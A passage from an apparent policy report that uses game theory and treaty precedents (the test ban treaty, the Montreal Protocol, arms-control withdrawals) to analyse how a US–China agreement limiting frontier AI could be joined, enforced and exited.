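Above 5.5%, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but not to hold back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to convince each state that the other will hold back, and it needs less punishment to do so.

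Holding back is the better bet for A if A thinks the chance that B will also hold back is above 10(1 − *p*) / (4 + 100*p*).

| Probability of catastrophe if anyone races | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 6% | 94% |
| 8% | 77% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% |

A government that estimates the danger to be just above the threshold needs to be nearly certain that its rival is complying, and inspections could not easily provide that certainty. A government that estimates the danger at 20% could accept quite patchy inspections.

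The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but it would if competition made both states careless. If one racer creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and two create more than 19%, A does better to hold back even while B races, so neither state needs assurance that the other will hold back. Few governments seem to see their position that way.

### When the two states disagree about the danger

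One sceptical government is enough to defeat the agreement. Suppose A puts *p* at 10% and B puts it at 2%. B expects 7.8 from racing against a restrained A, so it races. A expects −19 if it holds back alone and −10 if it races too, so it also races, even though it would have preferred mutual restraint.

Disagreement on this scale is realistic. The two median estimates from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% and 10%, fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below it. Governments that agree on the probability may still disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be. If a state put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, its threshold would fall to about 0.6%.

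Doubt about the other side's beliefs can do the same damage. Suppose both states privately put the danger at 10%, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is unconcerned and will race. A can then be at most 60% sure that B will hold back, which is less than the 64% it needs, so it races. B expects this and races too, even though both would have been content to hold back. Joint testing of models might therefore be worth doing before anyone negotiates a limit, since each government would learn what evidence the other had seen and how worried it was.

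Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued on 17 November that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the game above, that is true only for a state that believes the danger exceeds the threshold and trusts the other to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, started from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the same two countries and found that the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth.

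Much of this depends on which game is chosen as the model. A one-round prisoner's dilemma is defined so that it ends badly, while a stag hunt always has a good outcome available. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, rejects Root's starting point in its title. The game Chinese and American leaders are in depends on what they believe about *p*, which none of these models can establish.

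### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

The economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that states would keep with nobody to force them. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no party would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In both of the models in his paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), such treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

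A simplified example with 100 countries shows why. Each country that cuts its pollution pays 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone therefore loses 1.5. Three countries acting together each receive 3 and pay 2.5, so they gain 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.5. So all three stay. A fourth country would pay 2.5 to get one more unit of benefit, so it stays out with the other 96. If all 100 took part, each would gain 97.5.

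If cutting pollution costs 99.5 instead, it is worthwhile only when all 100 countries join. They all do, because any refusal would end the deal, but each gains only 0.5.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries can be too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since few states can build frontier systems. In a weakest-link problem, each capable state also knows that leaving could end the others' restraint.

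But this reason for staying conflicts with the aim of making an agreement that can survive a departure. The three countries in the example stay because the treaty would collapse if any one of them left. If the others could carry on without it, a member could leave and still benefit from their restraint. Drafters who make an agreement that can survive one defection therefore have to give members another reason to stay.

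Barrett (2005), in *The theory of international environmental agreements*, distinguished enforcing compliance from enforcing participation. A penalty for parties that break the rules does not affect a state that never joined, and may give it a reason to stay out. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argued that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. A well-designed treaty would then change the incentives so that each state wants to join once enough others have.

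### The test ban treaty and the Montreal Protocol

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These states had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule ensured that none of them would have to give up testing while a rival on the list stayed free to test, but it also gave each of them a veto. India, one of the 44, objected and refused to sign. The treaty has never entered into force. At the end of 2023 it still lacked ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia, which had revoked its ratification that year.

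Requiring a long list of states to ratify makes an agreement fragile, even if nearly all of them are willing. If 44 states each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

The treaty has still had some value. Its monitoring stations operate even though it is not in force, and from 1999 to 2023 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. But the parties have no right to demand on-site inspections. An AI treaty in the same position might lose more, because a training run, unlike a nuclear test, can't be detected by seismometers on other continents.

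The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. It entered into force at the start of 1989. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year, and later had to stop exporting to them. A non-party was exempt from these restrictions if it showed that it met the limits anyway. Each new member increased the share of the market closed to non-parties, which made joining more attractive. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

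Trade restrictions probably weren't the only reason countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to help them pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Companies had also found affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. But a government that wants to be first to superintelligence has no obvious substitute for it.

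### Writing an entry rule for AI

Many environmental treaties set a minimum number of members, though it is a little odd that governments hoping to free-ride would agree to one. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explained this with a model in which states negotiate the minimum before deciding whether to join. In the model, states accept a binding minimum because it holds together a coalition whose members would otherwise be tempted to leave the work to others.

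*Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* tested a similar idea in experiments where players voted on the membership requirement. The rule worked very well when the best outcome required every player to join. When it required only some of them, players often blocked coalitions that would have benefited them, perhaps because they resented the free riders. An AI treaty that needs every capable state is closer to the first case, although the laboratory players had far less at stake and did not have to consult military leaders.

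Copying Montreal's two-thirds rule would be a mistake, however. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 15%. The United States and ten small countries could bring the treaty into force without China, so the US Senate would be wise to reject it. A 90% threshold would require both the United States and China to join, while letting other states with up to 10% of the chips stay out. But the shares will change, and governments can dispute the count. A simpler rule would require ratification by the United States, China and states that hold a large share of the remaining chips.

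Drafters could also let willing states begin early. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for entry into force but allowed each state to waive them for itself. A small state could accept AI inspections under such a waiver at little risk, but the United States or China would be unlikely to waive a requirement that the other join.

### What could win over a reluctant state

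In the game, an inducement works by changing one of the numbers, and which one it needs to change depends on why the state is reluctant.

A state that fears being left behind needs protection against the loss of 10 it would suffer if it held back while its rival raced. If a security guarantee cut that loss to 2, then with *p* at 10% the state would need to be only 26% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 64%. But the guarantee doesn't change the 5.5% threshold, so it has no effect on a state that thinks racing is safe.

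A state that thinks racing is safe needs a better reward for restraint. Raising the value of restraint from 4 to 6 lowers the threshold to about 3.6%. To win over a government that puts the danger at 2%, the other parties would have to make restraint worth more than 7.8, nearly twice its original value. Few would offer that much to a state they thought was underestimating the risk, but they might have no easier way to get its signature.

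**Security guarantees** are hard to make believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Patell and Guest worry that a frightened rival might take extreme preventive action, even if its fear turned out to be technically unfounded. Written assurances have failed before. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. A government would have more reason to trust inspections it could carry out itself.

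**Access to chips** would appeal most to states that can't make their own, but it would also give them the means to break the agreement. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips in a monitored data centre, or paid access to computing in another country, would be safer to offer because the supplier could cut them off.

The offer may be losing its appeal for China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while building up their own supply chain, which Bessent thought was probably many years behind. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese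 access further, including access to rented computing power in overseas data centres.

The United States and China also depend on each other. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that several American chipmakers earned more in China than at home. China, which controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earths, answered American pressure with export controls on them. A Montreal-style trade ban would therefore be strong against a small non-party but expensive to use against China. It might fail against the United States, since American companies design most of the chips.

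Shared benefits, such as cheap use of existing models or medicines that members develop with permitted systems, would attract poorer states without giving them the means to train a dangerous model. These benefits would do little to attract the two states that already have the models.

### Three places to start

The United States and China could negotiate first and invite the others later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 grew out of a draft that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on in this way. Scher and colleagues' plan for American and Chinese inspectors to jointly approve larger training runs would suit this approach. Either country can defeat the plan by staying out. If both join, the next danger is a third state that becomes capable of defeating the agreement as algorithms improve, particularly one that resents rules two rivals have written for it. India,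 Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

A coalition of middle powers could begin without waiting for the United States or China, possibly starting with the 22 countries that declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. The coalition would be much stronger if it included the countries that supply the chip industry. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan and South Korea make most of the leading chips and the memory used with them. If these states made supplies conditional on restraint, the United States and China would both have to take the coalition's demands seriously.

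But the United States or China can defeat this coalition too, by continuing to use the chips and laboratories it already has. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military protection, so they would take a serious risk by threatening the United States' largest industry. Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, many countries destroyed their stocks even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out and kept theirs. The treaty was still worthwhile because each mine destroyed can no longer hurt anyone. With an AI agreement, the states that stayed out might be the only ones whose participation mattered.

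The third approach is a framework convention, a treaty open to all states that sets out general duties and institutions first and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Climate negotiators had less success with the same approach. They adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) traces the move from Kyoto to the Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target.

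The absence of any one state is unlikely to defeat a framework convention, because the convention requires so little of its members. The protocol, which limits AI, would fail if either the United States or China stayed out. Talks open to all states could still give smaller states a voice and produce common definitions, but they are slow, and every year of negotiation would allow better algorithms to make a compute cap harder to enforce.

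If loss of control is the main fear, the two-power core is the best place to start, because it is the only one of the three approaches that deals with today's most capable states first. It is also the hardest to arrange. In the meantime, middle powers could draft an agreement, prepare an inspection system, and decide what they would do about supplies if talks between Washington and Beijing failed.

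### The case for American leadership over treaties

Some critics think the United States should not seek a binding agreement with its rivals. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that continued American leadership is a better route to safety. They consider dialogue with other countries wise but formal constraints on American AI foolish.

Much of their case is about China. They expect illiberal states to ignore any agreement or use it to catch up, and cite China's refusal to sign even a non-binding document on the responsible military use of AI. They also think states cheat when their security is at stake. If China then led in AI, it would shape the technology around its own values, with less privacy and accountability.

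McBride and Thierer also doubt that a treaty could work. People in a single country don't agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" model is, so rival governments are unlikely to agree either. Nuclear inspectors can look for scarce materials and bulky equipment, but AI inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse. They add that training is rapidly becoming affordable for more countries and companies, and that limits on AI might conflict with America's constitutional protection of free speech.

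Much of this depends on what the treaty limits. Governments can count chips or cap training compute without agreeing on what "aligned" means. If the treaty enters into force only when China ratifies, the United States would not have to disarm alone, though China could still cheat. The point about falling costs is harder to answer, since cheaper training does let more states build dangerous systems and does weaken inspections. But that is not clearly a reason to race, because those states could also build such systems if there were no treaty.

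An essay in Lawfare argues that a close race makes a truce more sensible. If neither side is sure of winning and the loser might be dominated or destroyed, both have reason to reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance of power. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race because China is close behind, but it is less persuasive to an American official who expects the US lead to grow. It also supports developing AI together rather than holding back, and does not by itself address the risk of losing control of AI.

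AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that both countries have logical reasons to compete, but warns that unchecked escalation could be catastrophic for them and everyone else.

The main disagreement is over *p*. McBride and Thierer treat extinction as a hypothetical scenario and do not expect AI to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If the danger is that small, the game above is a prisoner's dilemma and their distrust of promises makes sense. If the danger is above the threshold, winning alone is worth less than holding back together, and American leadership does not solve the problem unless the United States can also build the system safely. A large enough lead could give it time to do so, but could also tempt it to use that lead before anyone caught up.

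### Where talks between the United States and China stood in late 2026

The United States and China were discussing AI, but neither had announced any agreement to limit how capable it becomes. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) records that President Trump and President Xi Jinping launched a dialogue on AI at the White House on 24 September. They also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, and left their larger disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved. The White House reported that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

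*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Even a channel that covered only accidents could be useful, because a government that learned early about a rival's escaped model would be less likely to mistake the damage for an attack.

On 10 November Bessent said the countries also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they also showed each other their results, that could bring their estimates of the danger closer together.

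The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump told the gathering that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not let others stifle it, IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported. He also said that AI's bad elements needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of their meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

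The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This agreement addresses a real danger and shows that the rivals can accept the same principle, but either could comply with it while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

In public, the United States was more reluctant than China, contrary to what McBride and Thierer's argument suggests. China risked little by Xi's words, since Trump had already ruled out global regulation, and they don't show whether China would accept inspectors in its data centres. An American offer of mutual inspections would have tested that. Instead, Bessent was saying that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The presidents planned to meet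 again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

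## Writing the terms of withdrawal

A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty will want to know how it could leave. If leaving is easy, the government risks less by signing, but it also has less reason to trust that the others will stay. Negotiators set the terms for leaving in the withdrawal clause, usually one of the last articles in a treaty. Where they leave something out, general international law applies.

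### The default rules on leaving a treaty

The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (a separate treaty from the Vienna ozone convention). China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined a treaty.

Article 54 allows a state to leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if every party consents. If an AI treaty required a year's notice and the United States wanted to leave sooner, it would need the consent of every other party. In a treaty with no other way out, one state that benefited from the limits could hold all the others to them after the danger had passed.

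One party's exit does not end a treaty with many members. Under Article 55, the treaty continues even if membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the text says otherwise. If the United States left, China would remain bound until it also gave notice and its own notice period ended. Chinese negotiators would probably insist on a clause releasing China at the same time, but that clause would let a single departure bring down the whole agreement.

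**Article 56** lets a party withdraw from a treaty that says nothing about leaving only if there is proof that the parties meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The party must then give at least 12 months' notice. A state that wanted to leave an AI treaty with no withdrawal clause would argue that the treaty implies a right to leave because arms treaties nearly always allow withdrawal. The other parties would reply that the drafters knew arms treaties had withdrawal clauses and left one out on purpose. Nobody would know whether a party could leave on a year's notice or not at all.

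Article 60 covers material breaches, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Secretly training a model far above the cap would qualify, but a late report on chip purchases probably wouldn't. If a treaty has two parties and one commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the others can end it only by unanimous agreement, but any of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

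A cap on frontier AI fits that description well. If inspectors found a single secret Chinese project, the United States could lawfully stop complying, and so could India, Japan and every other party.

The convention sets some limits on this. A state must announce what it intends to do and, except in cases of "special urgency", wait at least three months for objections. While the treaty is suspended, the parties must not obstruct its resumption, and training a superintelligence would surely obstruct it. But a government that thinks its rival is weeks from superintelligence will say the case is urgent. Waiting is also legally risky, because under Article 45 a state that knows of a breach and carries on as before can lose the right to invoke that breach.

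Drafters can replace most of Article 60's rules, because a treaty's own provisions on breach override them. An AI treaty could bar parties from suspending their obligations until inspectors had confirmed the violation, and require the first response to target only the violator.

Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach caused.

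Finke thinks a member of an AI treaty would be most likely to invoke this article if a non-party gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That claim would probably fail. Negotiators would have foreseen such a non-party, since almost everyone who writes about these treaties worries about one. An outsider's project also would not change what a cap on training requires, though it would make the cap more frightening to obey.

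The International Court of Justice took a similarly strict view in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, the project's worsening economics and new environmental knowledge. The court held that the new knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty already contained procedures for taking it into account. The same reasoning would apply to an AI treaty with regular reviews. Its drafters could make Hungary's argument even harder to use by listing in the preamble the changes they expect, such as better algorithms, cheaper chips and a non-party that races. This would deny a frightened government a legal argument for withdrawing, without reducing its fear.

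### Seven treaties and the states that left them

Past negotiators have mostly written their own exit terms. Three of the treaties below have not come up yet. The Washington Naval Treaty capped warships, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. "Supreme interests" refers to a clause that lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

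| Treaty | Terms of exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | In force at least until the end of 1936. Two years' notice. One power's notice ends the treaty for all. | Japan gave notice in December 1934. The treaty ended for all five powers on 31 December 1936. |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | Supreme interests. Three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the UN Security Council. | North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. |
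| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Supreme interests. Six months' notice, with reasons. | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Supreme interests. Three months' notice, with reasons, to the other parties and the Security Council. | No state has left. |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Supreme interests. Six months' notice, with reasons. | The United States accused Russia of a breach, gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. |
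| Mine ban treaty, 1997 | Six months' notice, with full reasons. No exit takes effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No notice in a party's first three years. After that, one year's notice without reasons. | The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. |

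Later accounts of these clauses are sometimes wrong. Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three months under Article X. Scher and colleagues write that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF Treaty, but the treaty had ended six years earlier. In 2025 Russia gave up its own moratorium on deploying the missiles the treaty had banned.

The supreme-interests formula has never stopped a determined state from withdrawing. Each party decides for itself whether events are extraordinary and whether they threaten its supreme interests, so nobody can overrule its judgment. The formula does require a government to explain its withdrawal publicly, which may embarrass a government with a weak excuse.

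Whether a treaty remained in force after a withdrawal depended mostly on who had left. The ABM and INF treaties could not continue without both of their main parties, and the Washington treaty explicitly provided that one power's notice would end it. The mine ban and the Paris Agreement continued after members left. An AI agreement built around the United States and China would be more like the treaties that ended.

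Departures also tend to spread. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement on multiple-warhead missiles, which had not yet entered into force. The five states that left the mine ban all border Russia, and their withdrawals took effect within eight weeks of one another.

Russia had never joined the mine ban, so those five governments were responding to a danger from outside the treaty. President George W. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by citing the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states, and American officials gave China's missiles as one reason for leaving the INF Treaty. Of the six treaties in the table that states left, three had departures that governments justified at least partly by outside threats. Drafters of AI rules should therefore expect that a party may want to leave because of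 an outsider.

Japan's naval engineers spent the two-year notice period before its withdrawal designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and a shipyard began building it ten months after the limits ended. The other naval powers had time to respond because a battleship took about four years to build, but a state with the right chips might need only days to complete a forbidden training run.

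### How often states leave

Withdrawal from treaties is more common than lawyers used to think. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. Many of these withdrawals were routine, such as when a state dropped obsolete agreements or replaced an old labour convention with a new one. They were also concentrated, since only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member.

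Helfer's figures provide a rough check on the 1% yearly chance of departure in this report's opening calculation. In 10 of the 12 five-year periods, withdrawals equaled 0.5% to 1.3% of all the ratifications states had made since 1945, or about 0.1% to 0.26% a year for each commitment. At those rates, an agreement that either of two capable states could end would have a 90% to 96% chance of lasting 20 years.

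Few of those treaties required a great power to give up a military advantage. The Washington, ABM and INF treaties did. Their parties spent a total of about 177 state-years in them before somebody gave notice. Three notices in that time works out to 1.7% per state per year, which would give the two-state agreement an even chance of lasting 20 years. The 1.7% figure is biased upwards, because it uses three treaties that are known to have ended. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone more than 50 years without a departure, and including it would pull the rate close to zero. The rate for an AI treaty could be anywhere in that range, so 1% was not an unreasonable guess.

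Negotiators seem to set longer notice periods for withdrawal when members have more incentive to defect from cooperation, a pattern Koremenos and Nau (2010) found across 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. An AI limit would give its members a very large incentive to defect, so by this pattern it should have a long notice period. The arms treaties in the table don't fit the pattern well, since their parties also had strong reasons to defect, yet most settled for three or six months.

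### No exit, a fixed term or a right to leave

The simplest way to stop states from leaving a treaty is to forbid it, but few treaties do. Helfer's example is the 1934 treaty that keeps the United States' lease of Guantánamo Bay from Cuba in force until both countries agree to end it. The founding treaties of several international organisations came close to forbidding exit by including no exit clause, but states left anyway when the pressure was great enough. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies had earlier left the World Health Organization.

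These states all came back within a few years and went along with the story that they had merely stopped taking part. This moderately supports a ban on exit, since it suggests that the legal tie made returning easier. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, because Indonesia could do the United Nations little lasting harm in 20 months away, but a state that left an AI treaty for that long might return with a superintelligence.

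A treaty with a fixed term doesn't require states to make a permanent promise. The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT had no end date, and allies including Italy and West Germany objected. The final text set a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. By then most of them had been parties for years and knew what burdens the treaty placed on them.

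A fixed-term treaty is vulnerable as its term ends. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021, and the two governments extended it only two days before the deadline. The treaty allowed just one extension, of up to five years, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Finke points out that AI developers who expected a treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing to speed up, and that lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments not to renew it. Any government could also leave at a renewal date without breaking the treaty or giving anything up.

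A supreme-interests clause gives a state some protection against the unexpected, and governments have accepted the wording for more than 60 years. Its weakness is that the state can leave with everything it built as a member. North Korea had reactors, trained engineers and plutonium when it announced its second departure from the NPT. It claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the other parties have never agreed on whether it left lawfully.

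Some treaties have allowed a party to exceed a limit without leaving. Britain, France and the United States signed a new naval treaty in 1936 to replace the one Japan was ending. If a country outside the treaty built ships beyond the limits, each party could exceed those limits as far as its own security required, after notifying and consulting the others. In 1938 the parties used this provision to raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The treaty lasted a little longer but did not survive the Second World War.

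An AI treaty could copy this and let members raise their cap to match an outsider's. They would keep inspecting one another and could lower the cap again if the outsider stopped. This would reassure a government whose main fear is falling behind. But if the danger is that nobody can control the system, matching the outsider only adds more systems that could escape.

### Four months' notice or twelve

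Two recent proposals for an AI treaty include a supreme-interests clause but set different terms for leaving. Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up the means of building the prohibited systems.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously well behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. The shortest planned construction time for a frontier data centre of about a gigawatt was 12 months, but the fastest anyone had built a frontier facility was around four. Finke chose the lower figure, which makes sense, because a member bound for longer than the outsider needs to build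 would fall behind. That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined.

The recommendation depends on assumptions that may not hold. Finke assumes members can neither prevent an outsider from adding chips nor reliably predict it. If they could watch the chip trade closely, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If builders got faster, four months would be too long. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

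Article XV addresses a different fear, that one country will leave to race for superintelligence and others will follow. During its 12 months' notice, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. Their draft also leaves the state open to forcible measures if it later tries to build superintelligence.

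Suppose a departing state has 100,000 H100 chips in monitored data centres. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, in about 11 days.

| | Finke: four months, chips kept | Article XV: 12 months, chips given up |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider starts a data centre that takes four months to build, and a party leaves at once to match it | The party is free to train just as the outsider's building is ready. | The outsider is eight months ahead when the party is free, and the party has no large clusters. |
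| A party leaves in order to race, and the others want to respond | They have about four months and 11 days before the run could finish. | They have a year, plus however long the state needs to get new chips and house them. |

Finke's clause protects a state that must respond to an outsider, and Article XV protects the remaining members when a state withdraws, but neither does both. Lengthening Finke's notice to 12 months without the dismantling would not be enough to protect the remaining members. They would get more warning, but the departing state would still have its chips and could finish its run 11 days after the notice period ended.

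A treaty could use both, depending on why a state leaves. If inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a forbidden system, members could leave on four months' notice and keep their chips. In every other case, they would have to give a year's notice and dismantle their chips. Members would argue about what the inspectors had to find, and a state that wanted to race would have a motive to exaggerate a foreign project or even help one. The treaty should at least require the evidence to come from someone other than the state that wants to leave.

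It is also unclear whether a state that ignores the dismantling duty could still leave the treaty. Helfer notes that an attempt to leave has no effect if it doesn't meet a treaty's conditions, so the state remains a party and is in breach. But Article XV tells the departing state to cooperate during the notice period without plainly making exit depend on it. A state that kept its chips for 12 months could argue that it had broken a promise but was no longer bound by the treaty. The mine ban treaty words its own condition better, saying that a withdrawal "shall not take effect" until the armed conflict is over. An AI treaty could say that withdrawal takes effect only when inspectors certify that the chips are gone.

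Someone has to accept that certificate. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the chips go to a place approved by the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Drafters would need to ensure that a council member loses its vote on its own withdrawal as soon as it gives notice.

Even with these repairs, no state would use Article XV to join a race, because it would have to surrender its equipment first. The article gives a way out to governments that are tired of the inspections or the expense. It effectively bars a government that wants superintelligence from leaving, so that government would have to stay, cheat or openly defy the treaty.

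### Whether a hard exit keeps states in

Helfer explains that negotiators must choose how easy to make withdrawal. If leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the others will hesitate to rely on the treaty. If it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may join and then break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

The evidence on joining is mixed, and most of it comes from low-stakes agreements. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 environmental treaties, mainly from 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign a treaty if it had a relatively long notice period. If a harder exit put governments off, they would be expected to sign less often. A long notice period also binds a state's partners, which is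 useful to a government that worries about others leaving.

That finding supports 12 months' notice better than it supports a duty to dismantle. Few of the treaties had long notice periods, and Peacock and colleagues observe that agreeing to 24 months' notice burdens a state little more than agreeing to 12, whereas handing over every large chip cluster would be a heavy burden. They also found that states preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before, perhaps because the same officials advise on one treaty after another, and a duty to dismantle would be new to every state.

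*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become stronger gives up more when it accepts a costly exit. Such a state will often want either an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins. Both leading states in AI might expect to become stronger, with American officials expecting their lead to grow and Chinese officials expecting to close the gap. Each would then resist a costly exit for itself while wanting one for the other.

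The effect on cheating is easier to see with numbers, again invented. Suppose a state gets 4 by staying in the treaty and would get 10 by building the prohibited system unopposed. If it leaves openly, it gets 5 under an easy clause, because the others respond, and 0 under a clause that makes it dismantle first. If it cheats in secret, it gets 10 when nobody notices and −10 when inspectors catch it. If the probability of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 10 − 20*q* on average.

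| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | With an easy exit | With a hard exit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Cheats | Cheats |
| 25% to 30% | Leaves openly | Cheats |
| Above 30% | Leaves openly | Stays |

A hard exit makes no difference when detection is poor, because the state would rather cheat than leave. When detection is good, a hard exit keeps the state in. It does harm only in the middle row, where the state cheats instead of leaving openly. That row covers a wider range of detection chances as leaving openly becomes more attractive. If leaving were worth 8 instead of 5, a hard exit would lead the state to cheat whenever the chance of detection was between 10% and 30%.

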